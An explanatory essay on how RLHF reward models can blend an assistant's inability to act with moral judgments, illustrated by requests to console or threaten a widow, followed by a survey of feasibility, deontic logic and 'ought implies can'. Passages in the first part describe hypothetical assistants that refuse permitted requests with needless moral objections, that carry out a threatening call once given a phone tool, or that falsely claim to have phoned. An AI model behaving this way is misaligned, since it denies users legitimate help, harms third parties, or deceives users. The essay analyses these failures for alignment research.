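# Separating feasibility judgments from moral judgments in learned reward models

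## What a reward model learns and why one score can mix two judgments

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the responses of another model, usually a chatbot, as human or AI judges would score them. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that earn high scores. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. The reward model gives each response a single number. That number has to reflect everything the judges cared about, which may include whether the assistant can do what the user asks (feasibility) and whether doing it would be morally allowed (permissibility).

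Take an assistant that can only write text, and a user who sends it four requests about a woman whose husband has just died:

- Draft a letter of condolence to her. The assistant can do this, and it may.
- Phone her with condolences. It cannot, though nothing would be wrong with the call.
- Draft a letter threatening her. It can, but it may not.
- Phone her and threaten her. It cannot, and it may not.

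The first three requests have fairly obvious good answers. The assistant should write the condolence letter, explain that it has no phone when asked to make the condolence call (and perhaps offer some words for the user to say), and refuse to write the threatening letter. The threatening call is harder. "I can't make phone calls" is true, no call takes place, and a judge will rightly prefer this reply to one that pretends to have made the call. But the reply leaves out the moral reason to decline. An assistant that has learned only the practical reason may go on to offer a script for the user to read over the phone, just as it would for the condolence call. It may also gain the ability to make calls without any retraining, because developers can make a tool available to a model by describing it in the prompt. The assistant would then have no reason to decline, and may well place the call.

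### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a dataset of such pairs as a list of triples, each holding a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Raters may give finer judgments. Lambert mentions in *Lecture 8*, a lecture on preference data, that raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Most developers nevertheless reduce these judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

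To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number for each prompt and response. They adjust the network until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then use the reward model to train the policy, which is the model that users talk to. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Human judges do not read most of these responses, so the reward model applies whatever it learned from the pairs, rightly or wrongly, to far more text than the judges have read.

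The link between scores and labels is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y1 and y2 for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the score. Then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Suppose the user has asked for the condolence letter, and the reward model gives a warm draft 1.8 and a stiff one 0.8. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will choose the warm draft 73 times in 100. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that the judges actually chose. If they chose the warm draft, the penalty is about 0.31; if they chose the stiff one, it is about 1.31, and the next adjustment pushes the two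 scores towards each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Because only the difference between the scores matters, 101.8 and 100.8 would have worked equally well. No score marks the point where a response becomes morally forbidden, and a low score does not necessarily mean that a response is wrong to give. Scores also need not be comparable across prompts, since adding ten points to every reply about phone calls would not change any comparison between two replies to the same request.

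The formula also relies on assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four, which it says often fail in practice: preferences are transitive, a single scalar determines them, their probability depends only on the difference in reward, and they are independent from one pair to the next. The scalar assumption matters for the four requests. A judge may think one reply to the threatening-call request is better because it is accurate about the missing phone, and another is better because it objects to the threat. Bradley–Terry has to measure both merits on the same scale.

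### What the label leaves out

A preference label records which response won but not why, a point *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) makes about preference labels in general. The rater often had a definite reason. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that raters typically work from instructions that ask about particular standards, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. It describes preference as a thin concept, one that orders two options and has no content beyond "better". It also criticizes researchers for using "reward" to mean different things, including goals, intentions, desires and values.

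Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that must pick up a box big enough to hold toys. Every comparison in the training data shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the judge always prefers the large red one. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly using colour alone. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it may then score the small red one higher. Each comparison conveys at most one bit of information, which isn't enough to show whether the judge chose the box for its size or its colour when the large box is always red.

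In the threatening call, impossibility and wrongness occur together in just this way. A toy calculation shows what follows. For each request, compare a reply that declines with one that complies, or pretends to. Let the reward model's score for declining exceed its score for complying by

a (if the act is impossible) + b (if the act is forbidden) − h,

where h is the value it puts on giving users what they ask for. Suppose the training data hold only two of the four requests, the condolence letter and the threatening call. From the letters the model learns that h is about 1, so it favours writing them. From the calls it learns that a + b is about 3, which puts the probability of preferring the refusal at sigmoid(3 − 1), or 0.88. Nothing in the data determines how to divide the 3. The table gives the probability that the reward model prefers declining under three divisions.

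| Division of the weight | Threatening call, no phone | Threatening call, phone tool added | Condolence call, no phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on impossibility (a = 3, b = 0) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Half and half (a = 1.5, b = 1.5) | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| All on wrongness (a = 0, b = 3) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The three reward models are identical in the left-hand column, which covers the only cases available in training. When a phone tool is added, the model that based its scores entirely on impossibility favours making the threat. The model that based its scores entirely on wrongness gets that case right but fails on the condolence call. Because the request isn't wrong, it prefers a reply that falsely claims to have phoned the widow. Simply making the reward model more moralistic therefore can't solve the problem.

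The toy example exaggerates in some respects. A real reward model is a neural network and need not compute its score by adding separate reasons together. It also starts out as a language model trained on a great deal of text about threats, which may incline it towards the moral reading before it is trained on any labels. Most importantly, a real dataset contains many kinds of request. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ambiguity as arising in individual samples. The objective models the label without capturing which dimensions decided it, and the reward model compensates by using patterns across similar samples. Here the similar samples would be threatening letters, which are possible but forbidden and so determine b, and condolence calls, which are impossible but innocent and so determine a. The ambiguity is worse when such cases are scarce. It is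 an empirical question whether a given dataset has enough of them and words its refusals so that a model could tell them apart.

Even many examples would not be enough if the judges were responding to other features of the responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeller may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. One refusal of the threatening call might read "I can't make phone calls", while another spends three sentences on why nobody should frighten a grieving woman. A judge who picks the second may be responding to the moral reason, the length or the sympathetic tone. Lambert's lecture lists many influences on the single score: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface in which the comparison appeared. Feasibility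 has no separate entry. A judge would presumably count it under honesty when the assistant claims a power it lacks, and under helpfulness when the assistant fails to do the job.

Developers often combine standards on purpose. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) uses a widely used dataset with two parts, one comparing replies for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both parts combines the two standards in a single score. A reply that declines the condolence call might then lose points for being unhelpful, while one that declines the threatening letter gains points for being harmless, and the score doesn't show which standard affected it.

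Using a single score is not in itself a mistake, because anyone deciding what to do must eventually weigh everything together. A reward model that had both a and b right would rank all of the replies above correctly, but its scores would not show the reasons for the ranking. With a and b both at 3, declining the condolence call and declining the threatening letter each beat compliance by exactly 2 points, the first because the assistant cannot make calls and the second because writing the letter would be wrong. A developer who sees only the 2-point difference cannot tell which refusal should stop once the assistant can make phone calls.

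### Three confusions

If a reward model fails to keep feasibility and permissibility apart, it can go wrong about an impossible act in three ways.

1. It can treat the impossible as forbidden. Because refusals of impossible requests and refusals of wicked ones both win their comparisons, the reward model comes to favour moral disapproval wherever the assistant has to decline. A user who asks for a condolence call hears that contacting the bereaved would be inappropriate. Given a phone, the assistant still won't ring.

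2. It can treat the impossible as permitted. The missing phone accounts for the whole refusal of the threatening call, and the moral objection never acquires any weight. This is the confusion behind the assistant that complies once it has the tool, and behind the one that cannot phone the widow but will gladly write out what to say to her.

3. It can treat the impossible as irrelevant, so that an act drops out of consideration because the assistant cannot perform it. Suppose the user asks how best to comfort the widow. A call from the user might be kinder than any letter, but a reward model that discounts phone calls altogether will favour the reply that never mentions one. Or the user asks whether it would be wrong to frighten her by phone, and the reply that wins is "I can't make phone calls", which does not answer the question.

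These confusions can look alike in a transcript. "I can't help with that" could result from either of the first two or, depending on what the user asked, from the third. It could also occur without any confusion. Telling these cases apart requires changing the circumstances, such as by adding the phone or replacing the threat with condolences, and checking whether the score changes when it should.

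### Rewards from rules, AI judges and automatic checks

Besides human comparisons, developers now get reward from AI judges, which may apply written principles, and from programs that check whether a task succeeded. An AI judge that only picks the better of two responses produces the same kind of label as a human does, and neither label records the reason for the choice.

Written rules can, in principle, do better. Gaebler and colleagues start from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should behave, and turn it into 329 separately scored criteria. An AI judge scores responses on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores for an active subset of 89. They estimate the starting weights from rankings made by an AI model, and a developer can then change any of them. The final reward is still one number, but its components can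 be inspected. Whether this helps in the widow's case depends on what the criteria distinguish. A criterion that gives credit for not assisting with harm might give full marks to "I can't make phone calls", since the reply assists with nothing. Gaebler and colleagues also come close to asking for a separate judgment of relevance, because they want each criterion to specify what the judge should do when a behaviour has no bearing on the conversation, so that, for instance, a plain factual answer isn't marked down for lacking critical feedback.

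Automatic checks are largely objective for mathematics or code, but they can still give the same score to an assistant that can't do a task and one that refuses on moral grounds. Suppose a program awards one point when a phone call goes through and zero when it does not. An assistant with no phone gets zero, and so does an assistant that has a phone but refuses to use it to threaten a widow.

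## Impossible, forbidden and irrelevant: the distinctions

An assistant without a phone and an assistant that refuses to use its phone both score zero on that check, so a judge needs definitions to tell them apart. Philosophers, logicians and linguists have developed some, mostly for other cases. Political philosophers ask what governments can feasibly do, deontic logicians study the logic of duty and permission, and semanticists study words such as "can" and "must". Their work also reveals a problem, because several sensible definitions give an impossible act a moral status for reasons unrelated to morality.

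### Feasibility

Whether an act is feasible depends on who would perform it and in what circumstances. Phoning the widow is infeasible for the text-only assistant but feasible for its user, who has a phone. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about.

An agent may be unable to do something for different reasons. Some acts are logically impossible, such as writing a condolence letter that is both shorter than fifty words and longer than a hundred. Others would break the laws of nature, such as delivering the letter to the widow before anyone has written it. Often the agent lacks the ability. A user who knows no Portuguese can't console her in Portuguese, though millions of other people could. An assistant that has the ability may still lack the means, such as a phone, or information,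 such as her number. In *Feasibility*, Stemplowska (2016) counts an action as feasible only when the people performing it know how to perform it.

Possibility is therefore not enough for feasibility. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) points out that an eclipse of the moon is possible, but no agent can be expected to bring one about. *The feasibility issue* (Southwood) gives the example of winning ten different lotteries in one day. Someone could do this with the resources they already have, but only by a fluke, so we would not call it feasible.

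Philosophers disagree about whether excessive cost makes an action infeasible. Suppose the user could attend the funeral only by selling his house to pay for the journey. Some philosophers define the feasible as what an agent can achieve without undue cost, moral or prudential, and on that definition attending is infeasible. Southwood objects that whether an action is too costly and whether it is infeasible are different questions, since one can always reply, "Yes, it would be terribly costly, but is it infeasible?" He adds that deliberation should exclude infeasible options but may include very costly ones if the alternatives cost even more. People hesitate to call costly things feasible, but in unpublished work with Matthew Lindauer, Southwood found that the hesitation could disappear once the costs were made explicit. This suggests that people had been using "infeasible" to imply that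 the costs were high.

So far feasibility has been a yes-or-no matter, but it also seems to come in degrees. The simplest measure would be the probability that the agent will do the act, and it is plainly wrong. Southwood will almost certainly not do a chicken-dance in front of his boss, yet he could. A better measure supposes that the agent tries:

feasibility of an act for an agent = P(the agent succeeds, given that the agent tries).

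Brennan and Southwood turned this into a yes-or-no test by adding a threshold. An act is feasible if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith use two tests. An act passes the first, a yes-or-no test, if it is compatible with every hard constraint, meaning one that nobody could overcome. The second measures how feasible the act is given soft constraints, such as habits and institutions, which make success less likely but can change.

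The difference matters as soon as an assistant has an unreliable tool. If its calls connect six times in ten, the feasibility of phoning the widow is 0.6, and whether it "can" phone her depends on the threshold chosen. Low feasibility isn't always a reason to drop an act from consideration. A surgeon with a one-in-ten chance of saving a dying patient should still consider operating. Feasibility also doesn't measure permissibility. If a threatening call would connect only one time in ten, the expected harm is smaller, but that doesn't make the attempt 90% acceptable.

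### Permissibility and relevance

The basic moral categories can be defined in terms of one another. *Deontic Logic* (von Wright, 1956), the essay that launched the modern field, starts from "permitted". An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden. If both doing and not doing it are permitted, von Wright calls the act morally indifferent, like smoking in a smoking compartment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) calls this last category "optional" instead, because volunteering for something dangerous may be optional without being a matter of indifference.

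These definitions describe how the categories are related, but a standard is needed to decide which acts fall into them. The standard here is morality, which may allow what the law or a developer's policy prohibits. Permissibility concerns whether an act *would* be morally allowed, so the question makes sense even for acts that nobody is in a position to do. For example, it would be wrong for the assistant to ring the widow to frighten her, even though it will never do so.

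An act is relevant to a decision if taking it into account could properly change the result. Relevant acts can fall outside the option set, which contains the acts treated as available. For example, a user deciding whether to pay for an assistant that can make calls should consider the calls his present assistant can't make. Many feasible acts are also irrelevant, as listing the first hundred prime numbers is when an assistant is deciding how to comfort a bereaved person.

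Who is asking also makes a difference. Southwood imagines a journal editor who is looking for a referee and thinks of Professor Procrastinate, who never finishes a review on time. The editor can reasonably rule him out because he won't finish on time. It seems much less acceptable for Procrastinate to decline the invitation for the same reason, even if he is right that he won't.

Southwood also worries that people stop considering an option once they judge it infeasible, although these judgments aren't reliable enough to be used that way. People call things infeasible because they think them unlikely or wrong. They also confuse a proposal with a narrower one. For example, a carbon-neutral economy seems infeasible to someone who is thinking of one with no rise in petrol prices. Calling an act infeasible because it is wrong reverses the first of the three confusions, where people mistake the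 impossible for the forbidden, and a dataset could contain both errors.

### One "can't" for two reasons

English uses "can" for both feasibility and permissibility. "You can't phone her" might mean that the line is dead or that it would be cruel to call at this hour. Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, gives "John can go home early today" as an example of permission, where "can" does not refer to John's physical ability to leave.

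The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed what is now the standard account of such words, in a series of works that includes *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977). She doesn't treat "can" as a word with a separate dictionary entry for each use. It has one meaning, and the context fills in two components. The *modal base* is a set of facts that the speaker holds fixed. It determines which possible worlds, or ways things might go, are live. The *ordering source* is a standard, such as morality, the law or somebody's goals, and it ranks the live worlds. One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every item in the standard that the other satisfies. The best worlds are the live ones that no other live world beats. Then, simplifying slightly:

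- "must do A" is true if A happens in all of the best worlds;
- "can do A" is true if A happens in at least one of them.

Suppose the assistant has a phone and four worlds are possible: it does nothing, writes a letter of condolence, phones with condolences, or phones with threats. If the standard's only item is that nobody threatens the widow, the first three worlds are best. "The assistant can phone with condolences" is then true. "The assistant can't phone with threats" is also true, because the threat occurs only in a world that ranks below the others under the standard. If the standard is empty, all four worlds count as best and "can" expresses simple ability, so on this reading the assistant *can* phone with threats.

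So "can't" may be true because of the facts or because of the ranking. *Modality and Language*, an encyclopedia entry, makes a similar point about the statement that Robin must pay a fine for double parking. That statement may be false because Robin never double parked, or because the bylaws impose no fine. Someone who hears only that it is false doesn't know which reason applies.

Languages differ in what their modal words specify. Kaufmann mentions St'át'imcets, a Salish language whose modal words specify the type of modality but not its strength, so one word can cover both "may" and "must". The German verb *dürfen* means only permission in a plain positive statement, but its meaning widens when it is negated. "Wir dürfen hier nicht aussteigen" can mean that we aren't allowed to get off here, or that getting off here would defeat our purpose. Translating a refusal into a more precise language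 won't necessarily recover the reason for it.

Kratzer's account makes impossible acts count as forbidden, which matters more than the ambiguity. If the assistant again has no phone and the modal base includes that fact, no world left to rank contains either call, so neither call occurs in a best world. It is then false that the assistant can phone with condolences, even when "can" expresses permission, and true that it must not, although nothing in the standard counts against condolences.

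### An impossible act in deontic logic

Deontic logic also has at least three ways of handling an impossible act A. O(not-A) denotes a duty to refrain from A, so A is forbidden if O(not-A) holds and permitted if it doesn't.

*The ideal-worlds convention.* Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system, assigns to each world one or more ideal worlds, in which everyone meets every obligation. An act is obligatory if it happens in all of these ideal worlds, permitted if it happens in some, and forbidden if it happens in none. A logically impossible act is therefore forbidden, because it happens in no world at all.

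Strictly speaking, this doesn't yet cover the missing phone, because an ideal world might contain assistants with phones. To reach practical impossibility, the logician has to choose the ideal worlds from those that are still attainable. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently devised a system that has this effect. Let *d* mean that all relevant moral demands are met, and define "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if *d*, then p". The proof is short:

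1. A is impossible, so not-A holds in every attainable world.
2. In particular, not-A holds in every attainable world where *d* holds.
3. By the definition, not-A is obligatory, so A is forbidden.

The system also assumes that meeting all the demands is possible, so whatever is obligatory is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this result as "Kant's law". Since the assistant cannot phone the widow with condolences, it has no duty to do so, which seems right. But under this system it also has a duty not to phone her, and that seems absurd.

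Few logicians would defend that duty as ethics. The encyclopedia describes the underlying rule, which makes every logical truth obligatory, as largely a convenience that keeps the system within a well-studied family of logics. Von Wright declined to adopt it. On his method, a compound act is permitted if at least one way of doing it is permitted, but there is no way of doing a contradictory act. One could argue that such an act is therefore never permitted, but one could also doubt whether the lack of a permitted way amounts to a prohibition when there are no ways at all. He found no clear answer in ordinary language and no logical argument that settled the matter, so he left the question open, holding only that a contradictory act is not necessarily forbidden.

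*The violability convention.* Other logicians hold that a duty must be one that somebody could break. van Berkel and Lyon include this among ten principles they formalise under the heading of "ought implies can", the idea that people are obliged to do only what they are able to do. In their version, if p is obligatory, then not-p must be possible. Substitute not-A for p:

1. If there is a duty to refrain from A, then A is possible.
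2. A is impossible.
3. So there is no duty to refrain from A, and A is permitted.

The convention has a reasonable motive, since a rule that nobody could break would serve no purpose. But it applies to the threatening call as much as to the kind one. If there is also no duty to do the impossible, neither A nor its omission is obligatory. While there is no phone, calling a widow to frighten her then has the same formal status as smoking in von Wright's smoking compartment.

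A logician can't simply add this convention to the ideal-worlds one. Standard deontic logic makes it obligatory that contradictions be false, so if every duty must be breakable, a contradiction would have to be possible. The logician has to drop a principle, and which one will depend on the logic's purpose.

*The option-set convention.* Another convention applies "permitted", "forbidden" and "obligatory" only to acts that the agent could choose. An impossible act is outside the option set, so it has no moral status. This fits Southwood's observation that genuinely infeasible ideas have no place among the options in practical deliberation, and it avoids both awkward results above.

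Treating an act as having no deontic status requires careful definitions. In standard deontic logic, it is a theorem that everything is obligatory, optional or forbidden, so no act can lack a status. And if "forbidden" means "not permitted", as it does for von Wright, an act without a status counts as forbidden because it isn't permitted. The logician has to restrict which acts these terms apply to. A dataset with a single tick-box for "permitted" would have the same problem. An annotator who left the box empty because the act could never happen would have recorded the act as forbidden.

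In a comparable case from law, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that before any statute covered storing people's search data, it may have been legally undecided whether a website could store it. One can represent such a gap by adding an operator that means "according to this body of rules". The rules may then leave open whether the practice is obligatory, optional or forbidden, even if they imply that it must be one of the three.

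The table applies the three conventions to the two calls that the assistant can't make.

| Convention | Threatening call, no phone | Condolence call, no phone | Matching confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal worlds, chosen from the attainable ones | Forbidden | Forbidden | The impossible is forbidden |
| Duties must be violable | Permitted | Permitted | The impossible is permitted |
| Only options have a status | None | None | The impossible is irrelevant |

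Each convention is defensible for some purpose. In each row, the cruel call and the kind one get the same result because the derivations use only the premise that the call can't happen, and no facts about what the caller would say. It is therefore a mistake to read "forbidden" in the first row as a judgment that the call is wrong, or "permitted" in the second as a judgment that it is harmless. A reward model that exhibits one of the three confusions makes an analogous mistake, even though it contains no logic.

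To get a moral answer, one has to suppose the obstacle removed and judge the act in that situation. If the assistant had a phone, the condolence call would be allowed and the threatening one would not. In Kratzer's terms, this supposition removes the missing phone from the modal base and leaves the standard unchanged. The change should be as small as possible. Supposing that the assistant has a phone doesn't change the widow's interests, but supposing that people could walk through walls would upset most of our ideas about privacy and trespass, and it would be unclear which rules to apply. For a logical impossibility, there may be nothing to suppose. Nobody needs a moral verdict on writing a letter that is both under fifty words and over a hundred, so the option-set convention seems natural here.

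### Hard cases

The man who would have to sell his house to reach the funeral can feasibly go if a buyer is available and the money would pay for the journey. Going is also permissible, other things being equal, though few people would say he is obliged to go. The size of the sacrifice bears on what he can be morally required to do. Southwood treats this question of demandingness as independent of feasibility: one might hold that people are never morally required to do the impossible but are sometimes required to make ruinous sacrifices, or the reverse. If the house wouldn't fetch enough, going is infeasible because he lacks the means. He could say "I can't afford it" in either case, so a judge would need to know the price of the journey and what he owns to tell them apart.

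Feasibility can also depend on the deadline. Southwood's example is the closure of Australia's offshore centres for asylum seekers, which people may judge more feasible this year than this week. Someone who thinks feasibility is yes-or-no can reply that "close them this week" and "close them this year" describe two acts, each of which is either possible or not. On either view, the description has to include the deadline. If the assistant has no phone now but will have one next year, "phone her today" is infeasible, "phone her on the first anniversary of his death" may well be feasible, and a reminder to make that call belongs in today's option set. Ruling out the anniversary call because today's call is infeasible would repeat the carbon-neutral mistake. The date doesn't affect whether threatening her is wrong.

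A friend who knows one of the widow's secrets tells a reporter, "I can't betray her." He is able to speak and would succeed if he tried to tell the secret, so the conditional account counts betrayal as feasible, and his "can't" most likely expresses a moral standard. But he might mean that he couldn't bring himself to say it. Southwood discusses a fictional Michael Phelps whose phobia of jellyfish is so severe that he can't bring himself to rescue a drowning swimmer, although the jellyfish are harmless and he would easily succeed if he tried. The conditional account counts the rescue as feasible, which seems mistaken to many people. Some philosophers reply that these people are wrong, but Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that this reply doesn't save the account.

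We can find out what the friend means without settling that dispute. If the widow tells him he is free to talk and he does, the obstacle was moral. If he tries and still can't, it was psychological. The same test works on a chatbot that answers a request for a threatening letter with "I can't write that." If it will write the letter for a villain in a play, where no real person receives it, then it was able to write the letter and its "can't" was a normative refusal.

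Wishes and plans are the last difficulty, because judging them is different from judging the act they are about. The widow may wish that her husband were alive, and the wish is neither foolish nor wrong just because it cannot be fulfilled. Brennan and Southwood call the claim that whatever is desirable must be feasible "patently false". Kaufmann separates the "ought" that places a demand on an agent from the "ought" that describes an ideal, which may hold even if nobody can bring the ideal about. In this second sense, "He ought to be here with her" can be true at the funeral even though nobody has failed in a duty.

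A plan is different again, because making one is itself an act. Suppose a man plans to call a widow and frighten her, not knowing that his phone is broken. He can't make the call, but he can still plan it and dial, and he can be blamed for both despite the broken phone. If he asks an assistant to write a script for the call, the assistant should refuse because of what he means to do with it, and it doesn't need to find out whether the phone works.

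## Whether "ought" implies "can"

A broken phone may well excuse a friend who had promised to ring a widow that evening, but it does not excuse a man who dials it to frighten her. Philosophers usually explain the friend's case by the principle that "ought" implies "can", which many of them credit to Kant. If the principle is true, nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and a reward model that favours doing one's duty should stop favouring it where the act is impossible. A minority of philosophers reject the principle. Since 2015, several teams have also tested whether ordinary people accept it, and their results contradict each other.

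### What the principle says

In its simplest form, the principle holds that if an agent ought to do an act, then the agent can do it. It follows that an agent who cannot do an act has no duty to do it. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) sets out this form before arguing against it. Philosophers disagree about how to fill in the details.

Much of the experimental dispute is about timing. In *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, Cohen specifies that if an agent ought to do something at a certain time, then she can do it at that same time. Suppose the friend promised to ring at six and his phone broke at five. On this version of the principle, he had a duty to ring until five and none afterwards. We can then consistently say that he had a duty to ring and that he couldn't ring, because the two statements are true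 of different times.

"Can" may mean ability alone, or ability together with opportunity. The friend still has the ability, because he knows how to use a phone and what to say to the widow, but without a working phone he lacks the opportunity. Cohen's version cancels the duty if either is missing.

"Ought" may refer to a final verdict or to one consideration among several. If a neighbour collapses at six, the friend should help, but his promise still counts in favour of ringing. Philosophers say he has a partial, or *pro tanto*, duty to ring, but not a duty all things considered. A cautious version of the principle covers only the final verdict, while a stronger one says that even a partial duty requires ability. *Right in some respects* discusses a version about reasons, with the example of Miyuki, who promised to meet Nishi at the pub but cannot get there. If reasons imply "can", her promise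 gives her no reason to go.

Cohen also makes the duty depend on the facts rather than the agent's beliefs. If the line is dead and the friend doesn't know it, then in this objective sense he has no duty to ring, though on his evidence he should still try.

In every version, the principle can only remove a duty. If the friend has no duty to ring, it follows only that he is permitted not to ring. The call would still have been kind, the widow still needs comfort as much as before, and somebody with a working phone may now have a duty to ring in his place. The principle also doesn't make a threatening call permissible. The duty in that case is to refrain, and an assistant with no phone can refrain from phoning, so the principle leaves that duty in place. The previous section's derivation that impossible acts are permitted relied on a different idea, that a duty must be one the agent could break,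 which van Berkel and Lyon list under the same heading. "Ought implies can" therefore doesn't support any of the three confusions.

### Arguments for the principle

The most familiar argument appeals to the unfairness of blaming people for what they couldn't help. Henne and colleagues reconstruct it like this:

1. People are not to blame for failing to do what they cannot do.
2. People ought to do only what they would be to blame for failing to do.
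3. So people ought to do only what they can do.

The argument is valid, but both premises are open to doubt. Against the first, suppose the friend smashes his phone at five to get out of the call. At six he can't ring, yet he seems to be to blame for not ringing. A defender can answer that he is to blame for smashing the phone, which he could have avoided. The second premise has a worse problem, because it leaves no room for excuses. Buckwalter, in *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*, asks what there would be to excuse if inability removed the duty. He describes a study by John Turri about an employer whose brain chemistry makes it impossible for her to give a deserving employee a good evaluation. Most participants said that her inability excused her for not fulfilling an obligation. Few said that she had no obligation and so nothing to excuse. If the majority is right, fairness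 requires only that inability limit *blame*, and a defender of the argument needs a further reason to extend that limit to duty.

Another argument starts from what "ought" is for:

1. To say that someone ought to do something is to guide their choice.
2. Nothing can guide a person into doing what they cannot do.
3. So it is never true that someone ought to do what they cannot do.

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suggest that ordinary people think in roughly this way. People treat obligations as constraints on action, and it would be rather incoherent for a constraint to stay in force when it can have no effect. The usual objection is that "ought" does more than guide action. Turri, in *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"*, separates describing a responsibility from encouraging someone to meet it. Telling the friend "You ought to ring her" is pointless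 encouragement once his phone is broken, but it may still be a true description of what he owes her. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong similarly proposed in 1984 that "ought" only *conversationally* implies "can". A speaker who says "You ought to ring her" normally suggests that ringing is possible, since saying it would otherwise have little point. But the speaker can withdraw that suggestion without contradiction, as in "I ought to ring her now, but I can't."

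The guidance argument also has trouble with inabilities that nobody knows about. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* describes a doctor who knows that drug A would cure her patient and that drug B would only relieve the pain. She is unable to give A but is in no position to know this. Under the objective version of the principle, she has no duty to give A. Yet everything she knows favors giving it, so a duty that depends on the hidden fact does not help her choose. At most, the need for guidance supports a principle about what agents can *tell* they are able to do.

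Peter Vranas gave the best-known conceptual argument in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007). In outline:

1. Whoever has an obligation to do something has a reason to do it.
2. A reason to act is a reason for a potential action, one that the agent might perform.
3. An action is potential for an agent only if the agent has the ability and the opportunity to perform it.
4. So whoever has an obligation to do something has the ability and the opportunity to do it.

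Vranas takes the conclusion to be a conceptual truth and intends it to cover partial duties as well as final ones. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Miyuki's promise seems to be a reason for her to go to the pub, and it would explain why she should regret missing Nishi. Kearns and Star, who hold that a reason to act is evidence that one ought to act, accept that people can have reasons to do what they cannot do. *Right in some respects* replies that a promise gives Miyuki a reason of the relevant kind only if staying away would be wrong in some respect, and that if she can't go, staying away isn't wrong in any respect. But someone who doubts that inability cancels duty will doubt this too. The conceptual argument is most useful for showing defenders of the principle what else they are committed to, and is unlikely to persuade anyone who already rejects it.

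### Promises that the promiser makes impossible

In Sinnott-Armstrong's best-known counterexample, Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a film, knowing he won't get back in time. By half past five he can't keep his promise. If his duty has lapsed, he seems to have escaped it just by going to the cinema, so Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that Adams still ought to meet Brown.

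Defenders of the principle reply that it does not excuse Adams. Until five he could still meet Brown at six and had a duty to do so, and he violated that duty by making himself unable to fulfil it. From then on he is to blame, and he has new duties he can perform, such as warning Brown and making it up to him afterwards. The two sides agree about nearly everything that matters to Brown, but disagree about whether "Adams ought to meet Brown at six" is still true at half past five.

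Cohen argues that absurd results follow if people keep a duty whenever they are to blame for losing the ability to fulfil it. A lifeguard who culpably let a child drown an hour ago would still have a duty to save that child, and a retired governor would still be obliged to sign a bill from twenty years ago. These examples count against the view that such duties last indefinitely, but not against the view that they last until their deadline. On the second view, the duty to save the child ends when the child dies, and Adams's duty to meet at six still holds at half past five but ends at six.

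Peter Graham's *'Ought' and Ability* (2011) argues against the principle using cases in which people can't stop themselves from violating a prohibition. Suppose a surgeon has an irresistible compulsion to kill one patient, whose organs would save five others. He can't refrain, so the principle implies that he has no duty to refrain. Yet a bystander may surely use force to protect the patient, even though the five will then die, and a natural explanation is that the killing would be wrong. One reply is that the patient has a right not to be killed, which others may defend even against someone who does no wrong, such as a sleepwalker with a knife. This reply saves the principle, but the killing is still something to prevent, whether or not the surgeon can control himself.

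### "Cannot" and "will not"

*Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, describes Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a certain book. He could accept the invitation and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the review won't appear in time. If he declines, someone less qualified will write it. As an illustration, the outcomes could be valued at 10 if he accepts and writes, 5 if he declines, and 0 if he accepts and doesn't write.

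Jackson and Pargetter say that he ought to decline, because accepting would in fact lead to 0 and declining to 5. They also say that he ought to accept-and-write, which is worth 10. Many philosophers find this combination implausible, since it means he ought to do the two things together but ought not to do the first of them. Possibilists, who disagree with Jackson and Pargetter, say that he ought to accept, because accepting is the first step of the best course open to him and his laziness shouldn't excuse him from it. An awkward result of possibilism is that a man who does what it recommends and accepts may leave the editor with nothing.

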